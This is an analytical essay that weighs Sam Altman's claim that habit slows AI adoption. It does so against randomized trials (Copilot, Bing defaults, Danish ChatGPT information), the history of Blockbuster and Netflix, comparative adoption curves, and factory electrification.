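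Altman has given his own reasons for thinking code is different. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, he called coding "a little bit special" because the models are so well suited to it and the world needs far more code than people write. He also said the models crossed a threshold around the end of 2025, partly because so many people were already using them for code that the companies could see where the models failed. If he is right, programmers changed their routine when the product became good enough. He thought the product for other office work was still far behind.

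Altman told Collison that he had felt he was drowning in messages, so in 2026 he built himself a messaging app using OpenClaw, an AI agent, and later replaced it with one he built with Codex. He was delighted with how well it worked, but by May he had gone back to answering his messages himself.

Altman built two apps to escape his 20-year routine, so he probably wasn't just stuck in it. He could see at once whether an app worked, but a reply to a colleague also had to sound like him.

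Programmers are a questionable counterexample because they are the "tech nerds" of Altman's remark. They enjoy trying new tools, and his point was that everyone else is different. Programmers' quick adoption of coding agents might explain why the industry is impatient with other customers, since its staff saw colleagues change how they worked in a few months and may have expected accountants to do the same. But it can't explain the forecast Altman says he made in 2023, because agents of this kind didn't exist yet.

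OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters provide some evidence against the objection, since they aren't programmers and moved to Codex faster than the engineers had, but they chose to work at an AI company. The spread of agents through established organizations on GitHub is slightly stronger evidence, because adopting agents in a large software project requires persuading its cautious members as well as its enthusiasts.

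Kristina McElheran's point that the other parts of a firm have to keep pace when one part changes also applies to software. Writing code is only the first stage. *Writing vs shipping code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, lists the others as fitting changes together across files, reviewing and approving them, and managing releases. Johnston and colleagues cite research finding that large gains on single tasks may raise final output much less, because people still have to do the later steps. So a whole team of programmers can give up an old habit without their customers noticing much.

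## Experiments that tried to change people's habits

Surveys and usage records can't show why people stay with an old routine. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a new tool, a payment or a piece of information, so if the groups later behave differently, the treatment is probably the reason. If the treatment removes only one obstacle, the experiment also shows how much that obstacle mattered.

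### An AI assistant in the inbox

Microsoft's Copilot works inside the programs that office workers already have open. It can summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply, or list what people agreed in a video meeting. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers for a trial and gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of them, who could choose whether to use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups for up to 24 weeks, using activity records from Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word.

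More than 90% of the workers who received Copilot tried it at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. The average worker used it in 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Dillon and colleagues think the decline more likely happened because curiosity wore off and some firms had held training sessions at the start than because people returned to their old habits. Some workers may also have decided that the assistant wasn't much help, since it was then in its first year. If people had kept returning to their old habits, use would probably have kept falling, but it leveled off with more than a third of the workers still using Copilot in a given week.

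Altman's example of a routine he can't break is his inbox, and Copilot changed email habits the most. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who received Copilot, including those who never opened it, spent 1.3 hours (11%) less. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before. The reduction appeared in the first month and lasted for the rest of the trial.

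The 3.6 hours may be too high because Dillon and colleagues attributed the whole average saving to regular users. If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less. The study also measured email time only from when someone opened an email in Outlook, so it may have missed time a worker spent asking Copilot about her messages in its separate chat window. The 1.3 hours doesn't depend on attributing the whole saving to regular users, and it is large for a tool that many of the workers seldom used.

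Regular Copilot users still spent as long in meetings as everyone else, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Regular users didn't write more documents either, but they finished the ones they wrote with colleagues about 25% faster.

Dillon and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a worker can make the change alone. She can change how she handles her email, but to shorten a meeting she has to persuade the other attendees. Workers with Copilot did become slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they can do without anyone's agreement.

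Microsoft's companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests another explanation. If an assistant takes the notes, meetings become more useful, so people may move more of their work into them and use up the time they saved. That should change the mix of meetings, but Dillon and colleagues found little sign of it. Their own explanation also had little support in the one test they could make. Workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues should have found it easier to agree on new ways of meeting, but their meetings changed no more than other people's. However, even in the better-equipped half of the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, so few teams could have reorganized around it. To settle the question, firms would have to give the tool to whole teams chosen at random.

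Use varied widely between firms. At one firm, workers used Copilot in 6.3% of the weeks on average, and at another they used it in 75%. A person's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while the amount of emailing, meeting and writing they had done before the trial explained 11.8%. If human nature were the main obstacle, use would probably have differed less between firms, unless some hire far more flexible people than others. Training and managers' attitudes are more likely reasons for the differences, but the researchers observed neither. About 70% of the variation remained unexplained even when they combined everything they could measure, and personal habit could account for much of it.

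Use may have been higher at these firms than elsewhere, because they all wanted to be early users of Copilot and Microsoft's marketing team recruited them. But Copilot was new and its users had little experience with AI, which probably held use down. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft. The researchers also couldn't read anything the workers wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the quicker emails were as good as the slower ones.

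### Paying people to use Bing

The Copilot trial shows how many people changed their behavior, but not much about why the others didn't. An experiment on web search separates the possible reasons much better, although it wasn't about AI. Switching from Google to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, takes about a minute and requires no training or cooperation from colleagues. This removes most practical obstacles, so the remaining reasons for not switching are mainly psychological.

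Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol all search with Google. Ann would prefer Bing, but she never thinks about which search engine she uses. Ben has never tried Bing and believes it is worse than it is. Carol knows both and prefers Google. Their usage records look the same, but they would respond differently to the same treatment. If someone makes them stop and choose, Ann switches to Bing, while Ben and Carol pick Google. If someone pays them to use Bing for two weeks and then makes them choose, Ann and Ben stay with Bing, and Carol goes back to Google. If someone changes their default search engine to Bing and then leaves them alone, even Carol may stay with it for a while, because she has to remember to change it back.

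In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested each of these treatments on Americans recruited in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A browser extension then recorded the participants' searches on their computers for two months. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom normally used Google. The table shows the results for the Google users.

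| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | About 40% |

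When researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing, and nearly everyone chose Google again. If habit alone had kept them on Google, having to weigh the alternatives should have led more of them to switch.

Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted and switched. After the two weeks, the researchers reminded them how to change back and asked them to choose a search engine, without offering more money. A third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. The people who switched had received the same question and help as the active choice group, and differed only in having used Bing for two weeks. In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

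The second answer leaves some doubt about the effect of the two weeks, because some people may have learned that Bing was good while others may simply have formed a new habit. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both interpretations. Either way, two weeks were enough to change a routine that many people had presumably followed for years, at least among those willing to try Bing.

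Many people also needed little money to try Bing. An offer of $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share of searches to 31% while the offer lasted, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it to 74%. About a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. How hard it is to change behavior varies widely from person to person, which an average doesn't show.

The default change is the best evidence for inertia. In that group, 81% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two days, then heard nothing more about it. Bing still had 66% of their searches after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those who had kept Bing why, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, meaning they stay with whatever search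 engine they have. Switching itself took negligible effort.

Altman could fairly cite this large number of inattentive people, but their inertia favored the new product. They had used Google before the experiment, and two days with a different setting were enough to keep them on Bing. For this group, the current setting seems to have mattered more than years of familiarity with Google.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt Altman's hope that a better product will change people's behavior. For some Bing users, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, so that the most relevant ones came last. Users noticed that something was wrong and rated Bing lower, but its share of searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been due to chance, although the true effect could have been as large as nine points. If people hardly respond when a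 product gets worse, they may not respond much to a modest improvement either, though this may not hold for an improvement as large as the iPhone.

Companies that sell AI could raise its use by switching it on for everyone, as appears to have happened with AI summaries in search results, but the increase would be weak evidence that people want it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people would be stuck with a search engine they dislike. They estimate that if browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose later, Google would lose 15 points and consumers would lose almost nothing. An employer could do something similar by switching on an AI tool for a few weeks and then asking each employee whether to keep it.

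How far the results apply to AI depends on how similar switching search engines is to adopting an AI agent. Google and Bing work in nearly the same way, so a person who switches still types words into a box. Handing email to an agent takes much more learning and checking. The participants were also people who do online tasks for small payments, so they were probably easier to persuade with $10 than the average American. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft's research arm and another had been a consultant for Google, so their ties were at least not all to one company.

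Still, the finding about mistaken beliefs probably applies at least as strongly to AI, because chatbots have improved much faster than Bing. Someone who tried one in 2023 and caught it inventing facts may have a very outdated opinion of it.

### Telling Danish workers how much time they could save

If people underestimate a tool, the simplest remedy is to tell them how good it is. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark and described the results in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT seemed likely to be useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching, law and programming.

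A year after ChatGPT's release, almost everyone had heard of it, and 41% had used it for work. Use ranged from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisors. Only 29% overall had used it for work in the previous two weeks.

On average, the workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks. But even when they believed it could halve the time for a task, only about 23% planned to use it for that task within two weeks. Another 50% to 60% did not intend to use it, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works, and the rest were presumably undecided.

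These people resembled Altman's description of himself, because they believed they had a better way and didn't plan to take it. The experiment tested whether more information would close this gap between belief and plans. Humlum and Vestergaard showed a randomly chosen group of workers how experts rated the time ChatGPT could save on tasks in the workers' own occupations. They surveyed people again two weeks later.

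An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, reports that the information changed workers' beliefs and even their intentions but had limited effect on adoption. The published version reports no change in use.

Two weeks is a short time to change how one works, and some people may not have had a suitable task. The message was also rather abstract. An accountant was told that ChatGPT could save time on a kind of task, but she wasn't shown how or given a chance to practice on her own files. Google users learned about Bing by using it for two weeks, which may be why they changed their behavior and the Danes didn't. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the contrast suggests that the industry will gain little by merely explaining its products better.

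When Humlum and Vestergaard asked people what was stopping them from using ChatGPT, the most common answers were employer restrictions and a need for training. According to Chicago Booth, fear of being replaced did not explain why some people who believed ChatGPT was useful didn't use it. A bank employee whose employer forbids ChatGPT may have no habits to overcome, and telling her how much time it saves won't help her.

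Humlum and Vestergaard conclude from the failed treatment that "these or other frictions" hold workers back. The words "or other" matter because the experiment rules out only one explanation, that people would use ChatGPT if they knew how much time it saved. The researchers didn't lift restrictions or offer training, so the experiment doesn't show that either would work. Habit could still explain part of the gap.

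The survey gives some support to that possibility. Among people of the same age and sex with similar finances, workers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work for each additional year of experience in their occupation. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared people at the same workplace with similar tasks, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. By that estimate, someone with 20 more years in the job would be about six points less likely to have used it. That is a small difference for 20 years of routine, and habit may not explain all of it. Workers were about twice as likely to say that ChatGPT saves less time for experts as to say that it saves more, so experienced workers may have less to gain.

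Sex made a larger difference. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely than men at the same workplace who did similar tasks. There is no obvious reason why women would be more attached to their routines than their male coworkers, so habit is a poor explanation for this gap.

### Employers, training and ready-made suggestions

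Danish employers soon became less of an obstacle. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) added a second survey from late 2024, bringing the total to 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. By then most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, many had their own chatbots, and training was common. Where employers took these steps, workers used chatbots more, and use differed less between groups of workers.

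Humlum and Vestergaard write that employers' efforts "boost adoption," but their survey can't establish that because nobody assigned the encouragement at random. Gallup's figures on supportive managers have the same limitation. The smaller differences between groups seem to be stronger evidence, but they would also shrink automatically as adoption approached 100%, because the groups that started ahead have less room to grow.

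*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, reports that a perceived need for training was the most common barrier among Danish workers who had not adopted ChatGPT. The paper also notes that chatbots are cheap and easy to open, so workers can in principle use them without their employer's help. Apparently, people can open a chatbot and still not feel that they know how to use it for their job.

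Training is therefore an obvious treatment to test, but employers often introduce it in a way that makes its effect impossible to measure. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes how the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave Copilot to about 175 of its roughly 11,000 employees for eight weeks in 2025. Participants first took a course of one to two hours, then had live sessions, recorded tutorials, office hours and a weekly email of common questions. The training included lessons on particular tasks, such as summarizing email and writing meeting notes. Because the same people received the tool and the training together, nobody can tell how much they would have used Copilot without the lessons.

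*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a better design, in which researchers randomly assign the training itself. Participants teach themselves to work with AI over a short period, such as three working days, and the researchers test them before and after. This can show whether training makes people more skillful. To learn whether it changes their habits, researchers would also need to check whether participants still use AI months later, when nobody is testing them.

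Some people also seem to need practice more than lessons. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed staff at an organization where 550 employees had Copilot licenses. Scientific staff were lukewarm at first but rated the tool much higher later. Administrative staff liked it from the start and changed their minds less. The researchers think the scientists had learned where Copilot was useful, and that the tool had not improved much. That would fit the Bing results, but the survey had no comparison group, so better software could also have raised the ratings.

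The most encouraging trend came from an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen human customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that use varied widely from person to person, but that average daily use rose during the trial. By contrast, use in the Copilot trial had fallen from its early peak.

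One likely reason is the product's design. Copilot users had to think of asking for help, whereas Alibaba's staff received a suggestion while they were already writing to the customer and only had to decide whether to accept it. They needed little or no new routine. Customer service is also repetitive, so staff could quickly learn which suggestions to trust. The increase came from replies that staff accepted in full, while the number they accepted in part stayed about the same. They may have come to trust the assistant for good reason, or they may have stopped checking it.

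### What was hard to change

These experiments involved different people and tools, so any ranking of the treatments is rough. In the Bing experiment, two weeks of use corrected mistaken beliefs and persuaded a third of those who switched to stay. Changing the default overcame inattention, but it also left people who preferred their previous option stuck with the new one. In Denmark, information alone changed opinions but not use. It is unclear whether training helps those who lack it, because the people who named lack of training as an obstacle were not the ones who were trained. The Copilot trial did not reduce the hours that people spent in meetings.

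Only some behavior, therefore, was hard to change. People readily tried new tools, and within a month many had changed how they handled email, but far fewer used the tool every week. Shared routines changed least, and a worwho still attends an hour-long meeting because her colleagues expect her there isn't acting out of personal habit. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In the Danish occupations most exposed to AI, most employers had introduced chatbot initiatives and new AI-related tasks were widespread, but workers' earnings and recorded hours had not changed measurably.

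All three of the large experiments took place before OpenAI launched Codex as an agent, so they can't show how people respond when they can hand over a whole task. They do make Altman look unusual, because he already has the tool, his employer encourages him to use it, he knows what it can do, and he has tried giving it his messages. Of the treatments in these experiments, only a changed default would offer him anything new. For example, an agent could by default sort his inbox and draft the replies before he opened it each morning. If he switched it off, that would show he prefers to do the work himself, but leaving it on would prove less, since many people who kept Bing had only forgotten to change it back.

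## How fast earlier technologies spread

Altman used DVD rental as an example of how slowly people change, because customers kept driving to Blockbuster after Netflix began mailing discs. The example can be checked against the companies' own figures.

### Blockbuster and Netflix

Netflix opened its website in April 1998 and began selling monthly subscriptions in September 1999. It rented only DVDs, and at the end of 1998 only about 1% of US households owned a DVD player. By May 2003 the share was 54%, according to an estimate that Netflix (2003) cited. So for roughly the first five years, most households could not have used Netflix, regardless of their habits.

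The subscriber numbers below come from Netflix's *Form 10-K* for 2004 (its annual report to investors), a 2006 Netflix earnings release, and Netflix's *Form 10-K* (2011). The store numbers come from Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* for 2004, the Herald-Standard, and the Los Angeles Times' *Blockbuster tells Hollywood studios it’s preparing for mid-September bankruptcy* (2010).

| End of year | Netflix subscribers | Blockbuster |
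|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.3 million | |
| 2002 | 0.9 million | |
| 2004 | 2.6 million | About 9,100 stores worldwide, more than 4,500 of them in the US |
| 2006 | 6.3 million | |
| 2008 | 9.4 million | |
| 2010 | 20.0 million | 3,425 US stores in August, bankruptcy in September |

Altman's basic observation is right. Blockbuster was still near its peak six years after Netflix launched, and it didn't go bankrupt for another six. By the end of 2004, 71 million households had a DVD player, but Netflix had less than 4% as many subscribers.

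But many more people had tried Netflix. Customers started 6.5 million subscriptions between 2000 and 2004, and only 2.6 million were still running at the end, so at least 3.9 million were cancelled. Some of these were free trials, and some people probably joined and left more than once. Netflix told investors that subscribers left because they didn't use the service enough, wanted to save money, couldn't get the films they wanted, or found delivery too slow. Not using it enough might be a matter of habit, but the other reasons are complaints about the product or its price.

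In 2004, Netflix charged $17.99 a month for up to three discs at a time, from a library of more than 35,000 titles. That was a bargain for a family that watched a film every other night but a waste of money for one that rented a new release once a month.

Netflix also charged no late fees. Blockbuster charged them until the start of 2005, and expected that keeping them would have added $250 million to $300 million to its operating income that year. Dropping them cost 12.6% of rental revenue in the first quarter, GlobeSt (2005) reported, but customers rented more often. In its results for late 2004, Blockbuster said its number of active members was rising for the first time in almost two years. The company was defending an expensive decision, so its account is probably somewhat optimistic, but customers do seem to have responded when the fees ended.

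Blockbuster opened its own DVD-by-mail service in 2004 and soon undercut Netflix's standard plan by $3 a month. The service signed up 750,000 subscribers in seven months but had only a little over a million after 16 months, according to Digital Trends' *NetFlix Shrugs Off 2005 Blockbuster Assault*, while Netflix added 1.5 million in 2005 alone. This suggests that people who wanted DVDs by mail didn't simply stay with the chain they already knew.

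Another rival, Redbox, had 26,900 disc-rental vending machines by mid-2010, The Washington Times reported. Its customers still went out to fetch a disc and took it back afterwards. Some of Blockbuster's decline therefore happened without people giving up their old routine.

Blockbuster's debt determined when it failed. Chain Store Age's *Blockbuster files for bankruptcy* (2010) puts the company's assets at $1.02 billion and its debts at $1.46 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *Blockbuster Inc. Ratings Lowered; Outlook Negative* had earlier cited heavy borrowing, lost late fees, and a shrinking rental industry. A chain with less debt might have lasted longer with the same customers, so the bankruptcy date is a poor measure of how long people's habits last.

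Netflix's later history is a better test of habit, and it is evidence against Altman's claim. In its report for 2004, the company expected "only modest consumer interest" in downloading films in the near term, and steady growth over the next ten years. By 2010, most of its subscribers were watching more by streaming than on DVD. They already had an account, and most plans included streaming at no extra charge, so switching took little effort. Subscriptions grew by 63% that year. Longer free trials inflated the total, but paid subscriptions still rose by 54%.

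Nobody can say what share of Blockbuster's business came from habit. Much of the early delay happened because people didn't yet own DVD players, and price, selection and delivery time explain some of the rest. Habit may also have contributed, but Altman's example doesn't separate its effect from the others.

### AI at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. The three economists, who run the survey behind the GenAI Adoption Tracker, copied the wording and structure of the questions that the US government began asking about computers in 1984. They then compared the results at the same number of years after each technology's first mass-market product.

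Bick, Blandin and Deming first estimated that just under 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI in late 2024, and later revised this to 45%. Their latest figure, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), is 62% for the second quarter of 2026. The table combines their results with the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which summarizes the first survey, and with smartphone ownership from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026).

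| Technology | Starting date | Early adoption | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% after two years | 62% after three and a half years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after two years | About 40% after five years, 60% after seven |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after three years | About 40% after 12 years, 70% after 22 |
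| Smartphone | iPhone, June 2007 | 35% after nearly four years | 56% after nearly six years, 81% after nearly 12 |

The smartphone figures cover all adults, including those over 64, and count owners rather than users. Pew's figure for chatbots, 49% of all adults after three and a quarter years, is the fairer comparison, and it is still well ahead of the smartphone figures.

Compared with earlier technologies, AI's adoption has not been slow, though its lead is smaller at work. In the first results from the study *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 27% of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, while 25% had used a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Revisions have since raised the estimate of AI use at work, and the study's final version concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work too.

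### When the clock starts

All of these comparisons depend on the starting date. Bick and colleagues date the PC from 1981, but note that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977. Counting from 1977 would make the PC seven years old in 1984 instead of three, so its spread would look even slower. They say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

AI's lead over the internet almost disappears if we count from 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to outside developers. By that count, AI took about six years to reach 62%, while the internet took seven to reach 60%. The comparison isn't fair, because the public could hardly use GPT-3 and people had used the internet in universities long before 1995. But it does show that AI's lead depends partly on counting from when a technology became easy to use.

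Altman's own comparison of AI with smartphones has the same problem. He thinks AI today resembles the phones of 2003, such as the Treo, before the iPhone. If he is right, AI is still at a very early stage, yet a larger share of adults use chatbots now than owned smartphones nearly four years after the iPhone came out. Either AI will spread extraordinarily widely once a good product arrives, or Altman underrates ChatGPT by comparing it to the Treo.

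AI also had a large advantage because most Americans already had the equipment to use it. Someone who wanted a computer in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine, and someone who wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a monthly contract. When ChatGPT came out, nearly 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and close to nine in ten adults owned a smartphone, so they could try it for free within a minute. Anthropic (2025), which has an interest in showing that AI is useful, attributes the fast spread partly to this existing equipment and to people being able to use AI by just typing or speaking.

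AI has spread quickly, but its head start makes that speed weaker evidence of how willing people are to change. A family that spent a month's wages on a computer in 1984 was far more committed to changing its habits than someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe. Fast adoption of something free and easy is consistent with Altman's view that people are reluctant to make changes that take effort.

### Extending the curve

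If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, two measurements are enough for a rough forecast. The forecaster first converts each percentage into odds, the number of users for every non-user. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the odds grow by the same factor in every equal period, so their logarithm (the log-odds) rises in a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Pew's figures for chatbots, with a ceiling of 100%, give the following:

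1. In August 2024, 33% of adults were users. The odds were 33/67, or 0.49, and the log-odds were −0.71.
2. In February 2026, 49% were users. The odds were 49/51, or 0.96, and the log-odds were −0.04.
3. The log-odds rose by 0.67 in a year and a half, or about 0.45 a year.
4. At 80% the odds are 80/20, or 4, and the log-odds are 1.39. That is 1.43 above the level of February 2026.
5. Dividing 1.43 by 0.45 gives 3.2 years, so chatbots would reach 80% in the spring of 2029.

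Some people will never use a chatbot, so a 100% ceiling is too high. A lower ceiling leaves them out, so the calculation compares current users only with people who will eventually become users. Smartphone ownership has stayed at 91% since 2024. If chatbot use has the same ceiling, it reaches 76% by February 2029 instead of 79%, and it reaches 80% about seven months later than with a 100% ceiling.

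Two-thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey, or 34% of all adults, said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. If none of them ever did, the ceiling would be much lower, at 66%, and use would be about 63% in February 2029 and never reach 80%. That is surely too pessimistic, since the question covered only the next year. But two early measurements aren't enough to distinguish this ceiling from a higher one, because the curves only separate later.

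Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) notes a change in Pew's question, and this change also affects the date. If five of the 33 percentage points in 2024 were people who had tried a chatbot and given up, the rise would be from 28% to 49%, and the same calculation would give 80% by the summer of 2028.

Bick and colleagues have asked the same survey questions every quarter, so their results offer a check. In their survey, the log-odds of using AI have risen by about 0.40 a year, at a nearly constant pace. If that continues, 80% of people aged 18 to 64 would use AI by about August 2028. Younger adults use AI more, so one would expect an earlier date.

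However, this method would have predicted smartphone adoption too early. Ownership rose from 35% in May 2011 to 56% in May 2013, a log-odds increase of 0.43 a year, almost the same as for chatbots. Extending that trend would have put ownership at 80% at the beginning of 2016. It was about 70% then, and Pew didn't record more than 80% until February 2019. The 2029 forecast for chatbots may also be too early.

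Even a correct forecast would cover only adoption, not depth of use. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the same three economists call AI adoption "widespread" but "shallow." In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The economists also looked at particular tasks, such as preparing a report. Fewer than 3% of these tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who do them.

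They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers doing similar work. They think people have to spend time learning where AI helps, and then carry the skill over to other tasks. The pattern may also arise because enthusiasts started earlier. If the economists are right, much of the shallow use is a stage in learning and should deepen even if people's temperaments don't change.

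### Why factories waited for electricity

The electric motor is the best-known precedent for a technology being widely used without much economic effect. The economic historian Paul David wrote about its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran down from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, so owners built narrow factories with several floors. The whole system turned even if only one machine was working. When electricity came, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

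The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without the shaft, a factory could spread out on one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. If one broke down, the others could keep running. But owners had to put up new buildings, retrain workers, and learn by trial and error how to arrange everything. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, when electricity drove a little over half of factory machinery.

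Habit presumably played some part in this, but David offered a better explanation. The owners' old factories still worked and made money, so knocking them down would have been wasteful. Owners often did better to wait until a building wore out or the business needed another. An observer in 1905 could have mistaken this sensible delay for inertia.

An office that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report faster is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old drive shaft. Both adopted a new technology without reorganizing the work around it. The office might gain more by asking whether anyone needs the report.

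People remember electricity because it eventually succeeded, which makes it a less reliable guide to what a new technology will do. A technology that was never going to raise productivity much would also be widely used with little effect in its early years, so the delay alone is not evidence that a boom is coming.

### Can AI do the adapting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned this history into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades, as those did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, getting people to use the products, and reorganizing firms and laws around them. A breakthrough speeds up the invention of methods, but reorganization can go only as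 fast as people and institutions can change.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives little weight to the early adoption figures, because the survey that found 40% of Americans using AI in August 2024 also found that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It also objects that comparing AI with the PC ignores both the hours of use and the price of a computer. The tracker's later figure is higher, at 6.3% of working hours, but most of the objection still applies.

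This is close to Altman's forecast of a smoother and slower transition, but for different reasons. Altman talks about people who like their old routines. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on organizations having to learn by experiment what works, and on the need for caution where mistakes are dangerous.

The task survey partly supports them. Based on the content of their work, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do. AI use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, and the economists cite privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Meanwhile, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about double the predicted rate. Medical secretaries are unlikely to be that much more resistant to change than laundry workers, but they handle confidential records and have less freedom to experiment.

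The opposing view is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could help organizations adapt to it. A capable AI agent might redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents a recent version of this view, in which highly capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job, and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Existing adoption data would then be a poor guide to the future, because they describe tools whose users had to do all the adapting.

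The argument goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) of a "drop-in remote worker." A firm would give such a system an account and software and tell it what to do, as it does with a new employee, without having to rebuild its procedures. He expected companies to make little use of weaker models before then, because fitting them into a business would take longer than waiting for the next model. On that view, slow change is to be expected before a sudden jump.

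Defenders of slow diffusion reply in the same 2026 review that regulation, liability, organizational change and infrastructure will delay adoption "regardless of capability level." That seems too strong, because a good agent can do some of the work that makes switching difficult, such as moving ten years of customer records, writing the training manual and answering employees' questions at any hour. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters changed tools within months once the product suited their work.

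But other obstacles don't shrink as the agent gets better. It can't give itself permission to read patients' files, or take the blame if it prescribes the wrong dose. Altman said in May that he answered his own messages because people care about dealing with each other, and a more capable agent wouldn't have changed that. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest in hospitals, courts and banks, and Aschenbrenner's in work where a firm can try an agent, check the results and undo the mistakes within days.
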